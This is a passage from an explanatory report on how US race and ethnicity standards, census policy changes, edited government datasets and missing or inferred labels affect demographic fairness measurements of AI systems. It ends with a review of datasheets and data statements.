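Their comparison of ethnic groups has a similar problem. They use "ethnicity" for groups such as White, Black and Asian, which US forms have traditionally called races, and for Hispanic or Latino, which those forms have usually treated as an ethnicity. Under this scheme, J-ADNI, a Japanese dataset, is 100% Asian, and BrainLat, from Latin America, is 100% Hispanic or Latino. Both labels are accurate but do not distinguish participants within either dataset. For example, a BrainLat participant of African descent has the same label as one of European descent.

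Singhal and colleagues also found no dataset that reported participants from Middle Eastern or North African groups. Researchers may have recruited none, but official US categories long included these groups under White, so some participants may be in the White totals.

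## How categories change over time

The rule that placed people of Middle Eastern or North African origin under White comes from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the directive in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. Its categories also shape AI datasets. The categories in FairFace and BFW derive from the census, and two popular machine-learning datasets, UCI Adult and Folktables, consist of answers to government surveys. Because the directive's categories change, two such datasets from different years can use the same word for different groups of people.

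### Three versions of one standard

The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes the first two versions, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) contains the third. These are the main differences:

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and Hispanic origin | Separate lists | Separate questions | One question |
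| Minimum categories | 4 races, 2 ethnicities | 5 races, 2 ethnicities | 7, all of equal status |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | One category | Two categories | Two categories |
| People of Middle Eastern or North African origin | White | White | Their own category |
| People with more than one background | One category only | One or more | One or more |

Under the 1977 rules, a person of mixed descent went into the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", so the label depended on other people's perceptions. The 1997 rules made self-identification the preferred method and let people choose more than one race.

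The main reason for the 2024 revision was that the separate questions did not work well for Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino (over 23 million people) either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". The new question lists "Hispanic or Latino" beside "White", "Black or African American" and the other categories, and a person who ticks only that box has given a complete answer.

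The strongest evidence for the change is a 2015 Census Bureau test covering 1.2 million homes, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews. The combined question sharply reduced the number of Hispanic people who chose "Some Other Race". The number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats, although critics feared that many would tick only the Hispanic box and not be counted as Black. But in a smaller set of interviews with Afro-Latinos, about half chose only the Hispanic box on the combined question, although they had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. The Office of Management and Budget still adopted the combined question and called for more research on this point.

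The test also measured how adding a category to a form changes people's answers. Without a Middle Eastern or North African box, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White. With one, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose the new box. Among Sudanese respondents, the share choosing Black fell from 98.4% to 87.2%, and 8.0% chose the new box. No Somali respondents chose it. Advocates had wanted the category to include all three groups, but the final definition names none of them, and Somali is listed under Black. Two datasets of similar Armenian Americans could therefore record different shares as White only because one form had the extra box.

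### Delays and a reversal

The 2024 standard took effect immediately for new data collections. Agencies had until 28 September 2025 to submit plans for changing their existing forms, and until 28 March 2029 to change them. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget moved the deadline for plans to March 2026 and the deadline for changing forms to 28 September 2029. In March 2026, it gave agencies another year to submit their plans but kept the September 2029 deadline. Several later documents, including the Congressional Research Service's April 2026 summary, still give the old March 2029 deadline.

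The most important form for AI researchers is the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.54 million addresses a year, according to the bureau's *Supporting Statement A*. In *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), the bureau committed to using the new standard in the 2027 survey, and it proposed the new questions in a public notice in December 2025. The next notice, in May 2026, left the subject out without explanation, according to *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) by the Census Project, a coalition that campaigns for a well-funded census.

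A supplement to the official listing, dated 11 May, showed that the Census Bureau would use the 1997 standard after all. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the bureau had pointed to its 2024 commitment as recently as April.

The bureau's stated reason was that agencies now had longer to submit their plans. A letter on the DC Sociological Society's website correctly objects that the extension did not change the September 2029 deadline for the forms themselves, but that deadline doesn't require the bureau to switch in 2027. The extension allowed the bureau to wait, but it does not explain why the bureau chose to wait after testing the question for a decade.

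Supporters of the 2024 standard see politics behind the decision. Talking Points Memo quotes a member of the committee that helped write the standard, who says the bureau was ready and eager to use it. Conservative groups opposed the standard for two reasons. Project 2025, a policy agenda from the Heritage Foundation, warned that the new data could be skewed to help progressive causes. The 2015 test is relevant to that claim because it examined how people prefer to describe themselves. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the official who now runs the Office of Management and Budget, objects to the government sorting citizens by race at all, a disagreement that no test of question wording can settle.

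The reversal leaves two standards in use at once. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, according to *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. A researcher who combines one of those surveys with ACS data from the same year could find Lebanese Americans in a separate category in one file and under White in the other.

### The proposal to stop asking

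In September 2026, the government went further and proposed a rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the ten-yearly census and change who counts as a resident (National Association of Counties, *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census*, 2026). The residency change would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the totals that determine each state's seats in Congress, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026).

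The argument for dropping the questions is partly constitutional and partly practical. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the census exists to divide seats among the states, and that this count should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) summarises the practical argument that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond, and that the government already holds records that could replace some of the answers.

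Opponents of ending race and ethnicity data collection in the 2030 census point out that race has been part of every census since 1790, and that courts and states use the results to enforce civil rights law and draw voting districts. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) adds an objection from the market research industry, which expects "significant costs and huge risk" for businesses that rely on its research.

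The effect on data users depends on what would replace people's own answers. The bureau already combines government records to work out people's race and ethnicity for some purposes, but Contreras notes that the proposal does not specify whether it would do so for the 2030 census. Under the 2024 standard, matching people to existing records is a fallback for when they cannot describe themselves. Records also preserve old categories, so a form filled in ten years ago might have had no Middle Eastern box. A clerk may also have chosen the race on it.

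The ACS could still ask about race, so the proposal would not end federal data on it. But the ACS is a sample, and the bureau weights its answers to match population estimates that start from the census. Without race in the census, the weights would have to rely on older counts or on records, and errors would probably be largest for small groups.

The bureau received nearly 150,000 comments by the 2 November deadline, and most opposed the rule. An analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% were against it, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The Census Project lists 153 House Democrats among the opponents and 45 House Republicans among the supporters.

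In November 2026 the rule was still a proposal and the bureau was still publishing comments, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. Michigan Public notes that Congress has the final say over the census, and the plan also faces likely lawsuits and a possible change of president in 2029.

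### How many people one category moves

The ACS has no Middle Eastern or North African box, so researchers have to estimate the size of the group from other answers. Meguerditchian's Pew Research Center analysis, *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (2026), gives two estimates for 2024. Counting only people who report Middle Eastern or North African ancestry gives 3.1 million. Adding people who qualify by birthplace, language, family relationship or race gives 5.2 million, or 68% more.

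Other estimates fall between the results of these two approaches. For 2021, Pew's figures are 2.9 million and 4.6 million, and the Cato Institute estimated 3.8 million from answers about ancestry and country of origin. In the 2020 census, which let people write in their origins, more than 3.5 million people reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin, alone or with others, according to PBS.

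The United States had about 340 million people in 2024, so Pew's range is 0.9% to 1.5% of the population. The choice of definition can change whether a dataset appears to represent the group. Suppose a medical dataset of 10,000 Americans includes 100 people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. By the narrow definition it should have about 91, so the group is slightly over-represented. By the broad definition it should have about 153, so the group is under-represented by about a third.

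None of these figures measures how many people would tick the new box. The Armenian results suggest that many people who qualify for it by ancestry would still choose White.

Even Pew's series changes its definition over time. The broad estimate rose by 580,000 between 2021 and 2024, while the ancestry-only estimate rose by 168,000. Pew used answers about race in the broad estimate only in 2024, so part of the broad estimate's rise may come from the change in definition. The effect is probably not large, since the broad estimate grew slightly faster per year between 2019 and 2021, before the change.

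### Datasets built on census surveys

UCI Adult is one of the most widely used datasets in research on fairness in machine learning. It contains 48,842 records from the Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey, and researchers use it to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Folktables, which Ding, Hardt and colleagues released in 2021 as a replacement, draws similar tasks from the ACS. Adult follows the 1977 categories and Folktables the 1997 ones:

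| | UCI Adult | Folktables income task | A survey on the 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | One value | Two values | Two categories |
| People of more than one race | No value | "Two or more races" | Any combination of boxes |
| Hispanic people | No column, only country of birth | No column in the task, though the full ACS file has one | A box in the same question |
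| A Lebanese American | Probably White | Usually White | Middle Eastern or North African |

Someone who wants to compare a model's errors by race on the two datasets needs a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. Folktables has two values for Asian people and Pacific Islanders and three for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and each group of values maps easily to a single value in Adult. But Adult has no equivalent of "two or more races". A woman with a Black parent and a White parent had to choose one race in 1994. Leaving such people out of the Folktables data doesn't solve the problem, because they remain in Adult under whichever race they chose.

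Converting data between the 1997 and 2024 standards loses information in both directions. Under the 1997 rules, a person who ticked only "Middle Eastern or North African" on the 2024 form becomes White, but one who ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" has no race to report. When converting 1997 data to the 2024 categories, researchers can't identify Lebanese Americans recorded as White unless the file also contains ancestry or birthplace. A Hispanic person who answered "Black" to the old race question might tick one box or two on the new form, and the Afro-Latino interviews suggest that this is hard to predict.

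Categories can also shift while the standard stays the same. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9%) in the 2010 census to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020, though both censuses used the 1997 standard. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. For instance, the 2020 form invited people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins, and the bureau could code what they wrote under a second race.

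The ACS adopted the same design in 2020. In Folktables, the 2018 and 2022 data have the same race column with the same nine codes, but many people who would have been "White alone" in 2018 are in "two or more races" or "some other race" in 2022. If a model is trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2022 data, and its error rate for White people changes between the two years, the model may have got worse, or the group may contain different people.

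Changes to a dataset are easier to deal with when they cause an error. From 2019, the ACS replaced the column describing how each person is related to the head of the household, partly to separate same-sex from opposite-sex couples. The original Folktables income task uses the old column name, so it fails on newer data and the user has to investigate. Changes to the race column cause no error because the column kept its name.

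Anyone combining years therefore needs to look up each year's question wording and coding rules as well as its list of values. The Census Bureau uses a code list to turn a written answer such as "Moroccan" into a category, and it proposed a new list for the combined question (Census Bureau, 2024). It also helps to check how each survey handled missing answers. These checks are easier with federal surveys than with most AI datasets, because the 2024 standard requires agencies to keep records of how they collected, coded and filled in statistical data on race and to make those records available to users.

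Published percentages also depend on how agencies count people who give more than one answer. The 2024 standard suggests three methods. Agencies can count a person who is Black and White in both groups, list each combination separately, or put everyone with more than one answer into a single multiracial group. The third method can move over half of American Indians and Alaska Natives out of their own row. Dataset creators who compare their figures with such a table might wrongly conclude that they recruited plenty of Native Americans, because the row in the table includes fewer than half of that population.

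### Edits to published datasets

All of these changes affected new data. A published dataset can also change, so two people who download the same file on different days may get different categories.

*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a study in *The Lancet*, compared current versions of US health datasets with archived copies. It examined 232 datasets changed between 20 January and 25 March 2025 and found substantial alterations in 114, according to *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January* (Collins, 2025). Most of the alterations replaced the word "gender" with "sex". The Journalist's Resource reports that only 15 of the altered datasets had a note about the change, leaving 99 (87%) without one.

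In a dataset about veterans, a column called "gender" became "sex", but the log that should list modifications was still empty on 1 May. Other examples include figures on strokes from 2015 to 2017 and a survey of nutrition and obesity, both from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The survey answers and deaths recorded in these datasets date from years before the edits.

The agencies did not explain the changes. Given the timing, the likely cause is a presidential directive of 20 January that required them to use "sex" instead of "gender". Freilich and Kesselheim also suggest that the agencies may have been trying to comply with it.

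The study compared only words, so it cannot show whether anyone also altered the data. Renaming a column still matters, because it changes what the numbers appear to measure. If a survey asked people for their gender, a transgender woman may have answered "female". Once the column is renamed "sex", a researcher would read her answer as her sex. An audit that counts sex and gender separately, as Singhal and colleagues did for Alzheimer's datasets, could also get different totals before and after the renaming, even if no values changed.

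Sometimes the available answers change. In 2026, the "sex" field in US cancer data collection lost its transgender options, which one person involved in the process described to KFF Health News as an emergency move in response to the administration's policies. A researcher who plots cancer cases among transgender people by year could see a sudden drop in 2026 caused only by the removal of those options.

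Voluntary projects revise their categories too, often to add options. Early releases of Mozilla's Common Voice recorded speakers' gender as "male", "female" or "other". More recent releases use "male_masculine" and "female_feminine", with separate values for transgender and non-binary speakers. A program written for an early release that looks for an exact match with "female" will miss every woman recorded under the newer label. That mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but nobody can tell which of the newer options the speakers recorded as "other" would have chosen without asking them again.

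## What missing and mismatched labels do to measurements

An AI system's error rate for a demographic label can change when the label is applied to different people, even if the system stays the same. This is easiest to show with invented numbers, because the true rates in real datasets are usually unknown.

### Gaps inside a merged category

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 people. All the figures in this example are invented.

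| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Black | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Under the US categories in force before 2024, Middle Eastern people count as White, so the White group has 700 people and 50 errors, a rate of 7.1%. The gap between the Black and White error rates is 2.9 percentage points. Under the 2024 standard, which separates Middle Eastern and White people, the White rate is 5%. The Black-White gap grows to 5 points, and the gap between the Middle Eastern and White rates is 15 points. Someone who tested the system once under each scheme might conclude that it had become less fair, although it made the same 80 errors on the same people.

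The error rate of a merged group is the average of the rates of its parts, weighted by their size. If part *k* has $n_k$ people and an error rate of $e_k$, then

$$e_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k e_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

which here is (600 × 5% + 100 × 20%) / 700, or 7.1%. A small part has little influence on the result. If the test included only 10 Middle Eastern people and the system failed on all of them, the merged White rate would still be only 6.6%. Merging can also reverse a comparison. If the error rate for the 100 Middle Eastern people were 45%, the merged White rate would be 10.7%, and the system would seem to work slightly better for Black people than for White people.

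The category "Other" is often a large merged group. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects disease in chest X-rays on five public datasets. Two of them, MIMIC and CheXpert, record race as Asian, Black, White or Other. "Other" covers 20% of the images in MIMIC and 28% in CheXpert, a larger share than "Black" in both. An error rate for "Other" is an average over several unnamed groups, so readers cannot recover the rate for any one of them.

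A breakdown by race alone also merges men and women. Yang and colleagues found that the model wrongly classed Black women as healthy especially often, and separate figures for race and sex would understate this problem.

Methods for making a system fairer can run into the same problem. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several such methods on prediction tasks from Folktables. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, either the gap between combinations of race and sex widened or accuracy fell for the worst-served combination. But rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases, so normal variation between runs accounts for most of the 69.9%.

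### People with no label

In a second invented example, an evaluator wants to know a system's error rate for one group. The dataset has 100 people with that group's label, and the system makes 10 errors on them. Another 300 people have no label, and the system makes 30 errors on them. Both rates are 10%, but the group's rate could still be different, because the unlabeled people may include members of the group for whom the error rate is higher or lower than 10%.

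It could be much lower or higher. If the unlabelled members of the group are the 270 people on whom the system made no error, the group's rate is 10/370, or 2.7%. If they are the 30 people on whom it failed, the rate is 40/130, or 30.8%. In general, for *m* labelled members with *e* errors and *u* unlabelled people with *f* errors,

$$\frac{e}{m+u-f} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{e+f}{m+f}$$

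Narrowing this range takes more information or an assumption. If the evaluator learned that exactly 60 of the unlabelled people belong to the group, for example, the range would shrink to between 10/160 (6.3%) and 40/160 (25%). With no labels, the group's rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Three of the five datasets that Yang and colleagues used have no information on race, so about 278,000 of the 859,000 images in total could not contribute to any comparison between Black and White patients.

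Analysts usually drop the unlabelled records, which gives 10% in this example. This is safe only if labels are missing at random, so that labelled members of the group are no easier or harder for the system than unlabelled ones. Losing a random tenth of the labels in a disk failure would only make the sample smaller. If the group's members declined to answer more often than other people, the group would look smaller than it is, but its error rate would not be biased as long as those who answered were typical of the group.

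More often, labels are missing for reasons related to the errors. Suppose a speech recogniser is tested on one recording each from 200 women under 60 and 200 older women, and it fails on 5% of the younger women's recordings and 15% of the older women's. The error rate for all 400 is 10%. If 90% of the younger women fill in the gender field but only 30% of the older ones do, the labelled sample has 240 women and 18 errors, a rate of 7.5%. Dropping the unlabelled recordings therefore understates the error rate for women.

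If the dataset has everyone's age, the evaluator can correct for this by counting each labelled younger woman as 1/0.9 people and each labelled older woman as 1/0.3. That brings the estimate back to 40 errors in 400, or 10%. The correction works only if, among people of the same age, filling in the field is unrelated to gender and to how well the system understands the speaker. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random" and the disk failure "missing completely at random".

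Missing labels also affect attempts to fix a system. Tomar hid labels from five training methods, sometimes at random and sometimes so that the largest group kept its labels four times as often as the others. Tomar then used an audit rule to pick the best method. Hiding labels changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the whole audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The repeat runs also drew different samples of people, which raises the second figure. Tomar kept the true labels for measuring the results, so the experiment does not test the problem in the invented example.

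### Converting one scheme into another

When two datasets have complete labels but different categories, a crosswalk can make them comparable by merging categories until both schemes match. In the first example, an evaluator with all three categories for the 1,000 people can reproduce the old White error rate of 50/700 exactly. Someone with only the merged figures can't calculate the separate rates, because any number of the 50 errors could have come from the 100 Middle Eastern people.

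Merging published rates also requires the group sizes. A simple average of 5% and 20% is 12.5%, well above the correct 7.1%.

Exact merging works only if each category in the finer scheme fits inside one category of the coarser scheme. Suppose one dataset has the age bands 18–29, 30–49 and 50 or over, and another has 18–24, 25–49 and 50 or over. They can be merged exactly only into under 50 and 50 or over. The people assigning labels must also have followed the same rules, and results from Khan and Fu's classifiers suggest that face datasets with the same category names were often labelled under different rules.

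Splitting a category takes outside information or guesswork. The best-developed method, race bridging, comes from US health statistics. It makes data collected under one set of race categories consistent with data collected under another, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories*.

The 2000 census let people choose any combination of five races, which gives 31 possible answers, while most states' death certificates still recorded a single race. A man who ticked Black and White in the census might be recorded as only Black on his death certificate. His death would then count towards the Black death rate, although the census had not counted him in the Black-only population.

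Parker, Schenker and colleagues (2004), in *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity*, explain how the centre solved this. A national health survey had asked people who reported more than one race which single race best represented them:

| Races reported | People asked | Chose White | Chose the other race | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native, and White | 1,593 | 74.0% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
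| Asian or Pacific Islander, and White | 1,147 | 41.2% | 39.6% | 19.2% |
| Black and White | 1,138 | 26.9% | 45.4% | 27.7% |

The simplest form of bridging divides the people who reported each combination of races equally among those races. Of 1,000 people who reported American Indian and White, 500 would count as American Indian. Using the survey's answers instead, and leaving out people who chose neither race, would give about 223.

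The centre used a more detailed method, in which statistical models predicted people's choices from their age, sex, Hispanic origin and county. The share of people reporting both Black and White whom the models assigned to White ranged from almost zero in some states to more than 50% in others. All the methods led to similar death rates, except for American Indians and Alaska Natives, many of whom report more than one race.

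Bridging assumes that people's "best" race is the one they would have given on a form that allowed only one. The models leave out everyone who chose neither race, including more than a quarter of respondents who reported being both Black and White. Parker and colleagues stress that the aim is to estimate the size of each group, not to reconstruct any person's answer.

An AI evaluator could use bridging to compare the racial mix of an old dataset with that of a new one. Based on the survey, the evaluator might count a person who reported Black and White as 63% Black and 37% White. Dividing that person's errors in the same proportions, however, assumes that the system works equally well for people who would have chosen Black and people who would have chosen White if asked to pick one race.

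The National Center for Health Statistics stopped producing yearly bridged estimates after the 2020 series. The 2024 standard makes bridging necessary again, and the Federal Interagency Technical Working Group on Race and Ethnicity Standards has released an "initial, basic bridging program" between the 1997 and 2024 categories. Agencies do not have to use it, and the group expects better methods once there are more data under the new standard. The Census Bureau said in 2024 that it was helping with this work, but its later decision to keep the 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey will probably delay the data.

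### Gaps measured with inferred labels

If nobody has recorded race, evaluators often infer it. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so regulators have tested other loans for discrimination by inferring borrowers' race from their names and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It puts the probability that a person belongs to race *r* at

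$$p_r = \frac{s_r\,g_r}{\sum_k s_k\,g_k}$$

Here $s_r$ is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to race *r*, $g_r$ is the share of all people of that race who live in the person's area, and the sum covers all races. Suppose 40% of people with the surname are Black and 60% are White, and the area is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all White Americans. The probability that the person is Black is (0.4 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.005), or 73%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

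An evaluator can then assign each person their most likely race and calculate the gap as if the labels were correct. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, whose records include the race they reported. They used a version of the method that adds first names, and matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for their age, gender and postcode area. The average premium was higher for Black voters than for White voters by $2.66 using self-reported race and by $3.42 using inferred race.

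Two effects change the measured gap in opposite directions. Inferred groups mix people of different reported races, so the weighted-average formula applies to them. Of the voters whom the software labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% White. The group labelled White also included 140,072 Black voters, almost a third of the Black voters in the study. This mixing alone would have shrunk the measured gap to $1.71.

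But the errors also depended on where people lived. The software was more likely to label a White voter Black in a mostly Black area, where premiums tended to be higher, and to label a Black voter White in a mostly White area. The inferred labels therefore partly measured location, which widened the gap beyond its true size. Adjusting for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with inferred race. The study is an unusually hard test for address-based labels, because the premiums were averages for a standard driver and could differ between voters only by age, gender and area.

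Overall accuracy can be high even when these errors remove almost all of a small group from the data. *STRATA* (2025) cites a test on Florida voters in which BISG classified about 85% of people correctly but missed 99% of those in the category "Other". In the North Carolina data, the software gave that label to only 13% of the voters who belonged in the category.

### Using the probabilities directly

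Evaluators can use the probabilities themselves instead of assigning everyone a single race. With weighting, a person with a 73% chance of being Black gets a weight of 0.73 in the Black group's error rate. Regression measures how the error rate changes as the probability rises.

Weighting and regression can give very different estimates of the gap in error rates. In an invented example, half the people in a test have a 20% probability of being Black and an error rate of 6%, and the other half have an 80% probability and an error rate of 9%. Weighting by these probabilities gives an error rate of 8.4% for Black people and 6.6% for everyone else, a gap of 1.8 points. In the regression, the error rate rises by 3 points as the probability rises by 60 points, which implies a gap of 5 points between probabilities of 0 and 100%.

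Whether regression or weighting is right depends on why the error rates differ. If the system fails on 10% of Black people and 5% of others wherever they live, regression is right. If it makes more errors in some neighbourhoods than in others, and race makes no further difference among people with the same probability of being Black, weighting is right.

Weighting tends to understate gaps because outcomes usually differ by race even among people with the same surname and location. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used North Carolina's voter records to check estimates of the gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 points. The most popular existing method for using BISG probabilities gave 24.1 points, and the paper's own method gave 48.5.

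McCartan and colleagues' method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Broad categories can break this assumption. For example, they point out that an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans on average, so surnames can help predict income even within the category "Asian".

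*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses regression and infers race from surnames alone, because an address can itself influence a loan decision. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and 2.2 with regression. Regression doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also adjusted the race probabilities to match applicants' incomes.

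### A gap estimated without anyone's race

The US Internal Revenue Service uses software to make many of its decisions about whom to audit, but it does not collect taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) inferred race from names and addresses to estimate the racial gap in audit rates from about 148 million tax returns for 2014. They used both weighting and regression to put limits on the gap.

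Let *Y* be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 otherwise, let *B* be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. If these probabilities are accurate and *D* is the true gap in audit rates, then in a large enough sample the two methods give

$$D_{\text{weighting}} = D - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}, \qquad D_{\text{regression}} = D + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

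The first covariance is positive if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both are positive, weighting underestimates the gap and regression overestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates.

Elzayn and colleagues checked these conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, and both covariances were positive. This is good evidence for applying the method nationally, but it comes from voters in one state, and the match succeeded for only 47% of records. The result also depends on the category scheme, which counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black.

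They found that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was only 0.54%. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes, the rate for Black taxpayers was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as high as for others. Without the assumption about the covariances, it would have been impossible to tell from the available data which group was audited at a higher rate.

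### Combining two incomplete datasets

Sometimes the information an evaluator needs is split between two sources. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census has occupations and ethnicities for the wider population. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) found every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, and calculated the gap in loan approvals for each.

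The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated cases, and the range of possible gaps contained the true gap every time. This is expected when both sources describe the same population, because the true combination is then among those the method considers. The ranges also contained the true gap when the researchers made the sources inconsistent. But they averaged 57 percentage points wide, so many could not have shown which group was worse off. The method also handled only three variables with two values each, and would need far more computation for realistic data.

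Even when incomplete data gives only a wide range of possible values for a measurement, that range can show whether the measurement falls below a threshold. In US employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's may indicate discrimination. Ramineni and colleagues trained a model on part of the UCI Adult data and used two incomplete sources to calculate the possible ratios of favourable outcomes between women and men, without records that linked sex to the model's inputs. Every possible ratio was below 80%.

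## What datasheets, data statements and data cards ask for

Estimates and ranges like these only partly make up for incomplete records. Several groups of researchers have tried to improve the records themselves by writing forms for dataset creators to fill in. The best known are the datasheet, the data statement and the data card, which differ considerably in their questions about the people in a dataset and the people who labelled it.

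### Datasheets

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a document listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small variation in one part can have serious consequences for a whole system. Datasets also become part of larger systems, which their creators may never see.

Datasheets for electronic components rest on international standards for manufacturing and testing, so two manufacturers who state a capacitance mean the same thing. The International Electrotechnical Commission develops these standards with the help of close to 20,000 experts. No similar standards exist for describing the people in a dataset. Gebru and colleagues offer a list of questions that they call neither complete nor prescriptive, and they expect dataset creators to skip some and adapt others.

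"Datasheets for Datasets" groups its questions into seven sections that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The main demographic question is under composition. Creators whose data relates to people state whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender. If it does, they explain how they identified these groups and how large each one is. Another question covers sensitive data, such as data that reveals racial origin, religion or sexual orientation.

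A question in the collection section is just as useful. Creators explain whether they observed the data directly, got it from the people concerned or inferred it, and whether anyone checked it. One example of inferred data is "model-based guesses for age". A full answer would show whether a race column contains self-reported or inferred labels. But the question covers the data in general, so a team could answer it for a dataset's photographs and forget its race column.

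"Datasheets for Datasets" has no question about annotators' demographics. The closest one is about who collected the data, such as students or crowd workers, and what they were paid. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators of language datasets may want to record annotators' native language or socioeconomic status, but leave that to the creators.

The subpopulation question also has a gap, because it covers only groups that the dataset *identifies*. A team that downloads a million photographs and never labels them can truthfully answer "no", even though the photographs show people of different ages and races.

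Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. The original release had no demographic data, so they took the figures from a later paper, for which three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image. According to that paper, 77.5% of the subjects were male, 83.5% were White, 8.47% were Black and 8.03% were Asian.

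This answer gives the source of the labels, which many datasets leave out, but it is hard to interpret. The three figures for race add up to 100%, and a reader cannot tell whether the workers had other options. The figures are a distribution of images in the text but percentages of subjects in the table. The two could differ widely, since the 29% of people with more than one photograph account for 69% of the images. The age bands do not match either. In the text, the youngest band is 0–10 and the next starts at 21, while the table has a band for 0–20.

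### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a form for language datasets. They started from the finding that pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with people's demographic characteristics, and argued that annotators' backgrounds also affect how they perceive what they label. They drew on fields such as psychology and medicine, where researchers routinely describe the populations they study.

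A data statement has two headings for demographics. Under the first, authors describe the speakers, including people who wrote the text. They give the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, as well as how many speakers there were and whether any had disordered speech. Under the second, they describe the annotators and the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, using the same five characteristics plus any training in linguistics.

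Papers that reuse a dataset can use a short form, which summarises the full statement in 60–100 words and points to it. Including ages in these summaries would help close the gap that Hua and colleagues found between medical datasets and the papers that use them.

Bender and Friedman accept that some of the information will be unavailable, particularly for text from the web, and argue that saying so explicitly is still informative. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which covers aggression and bias on social media, states for example that all its data came from the internet and that the team can identify only the speakers' language. It adds that many commenters were probably Indian or Bangladeshi, but warns that the team has no data to support this assumption.

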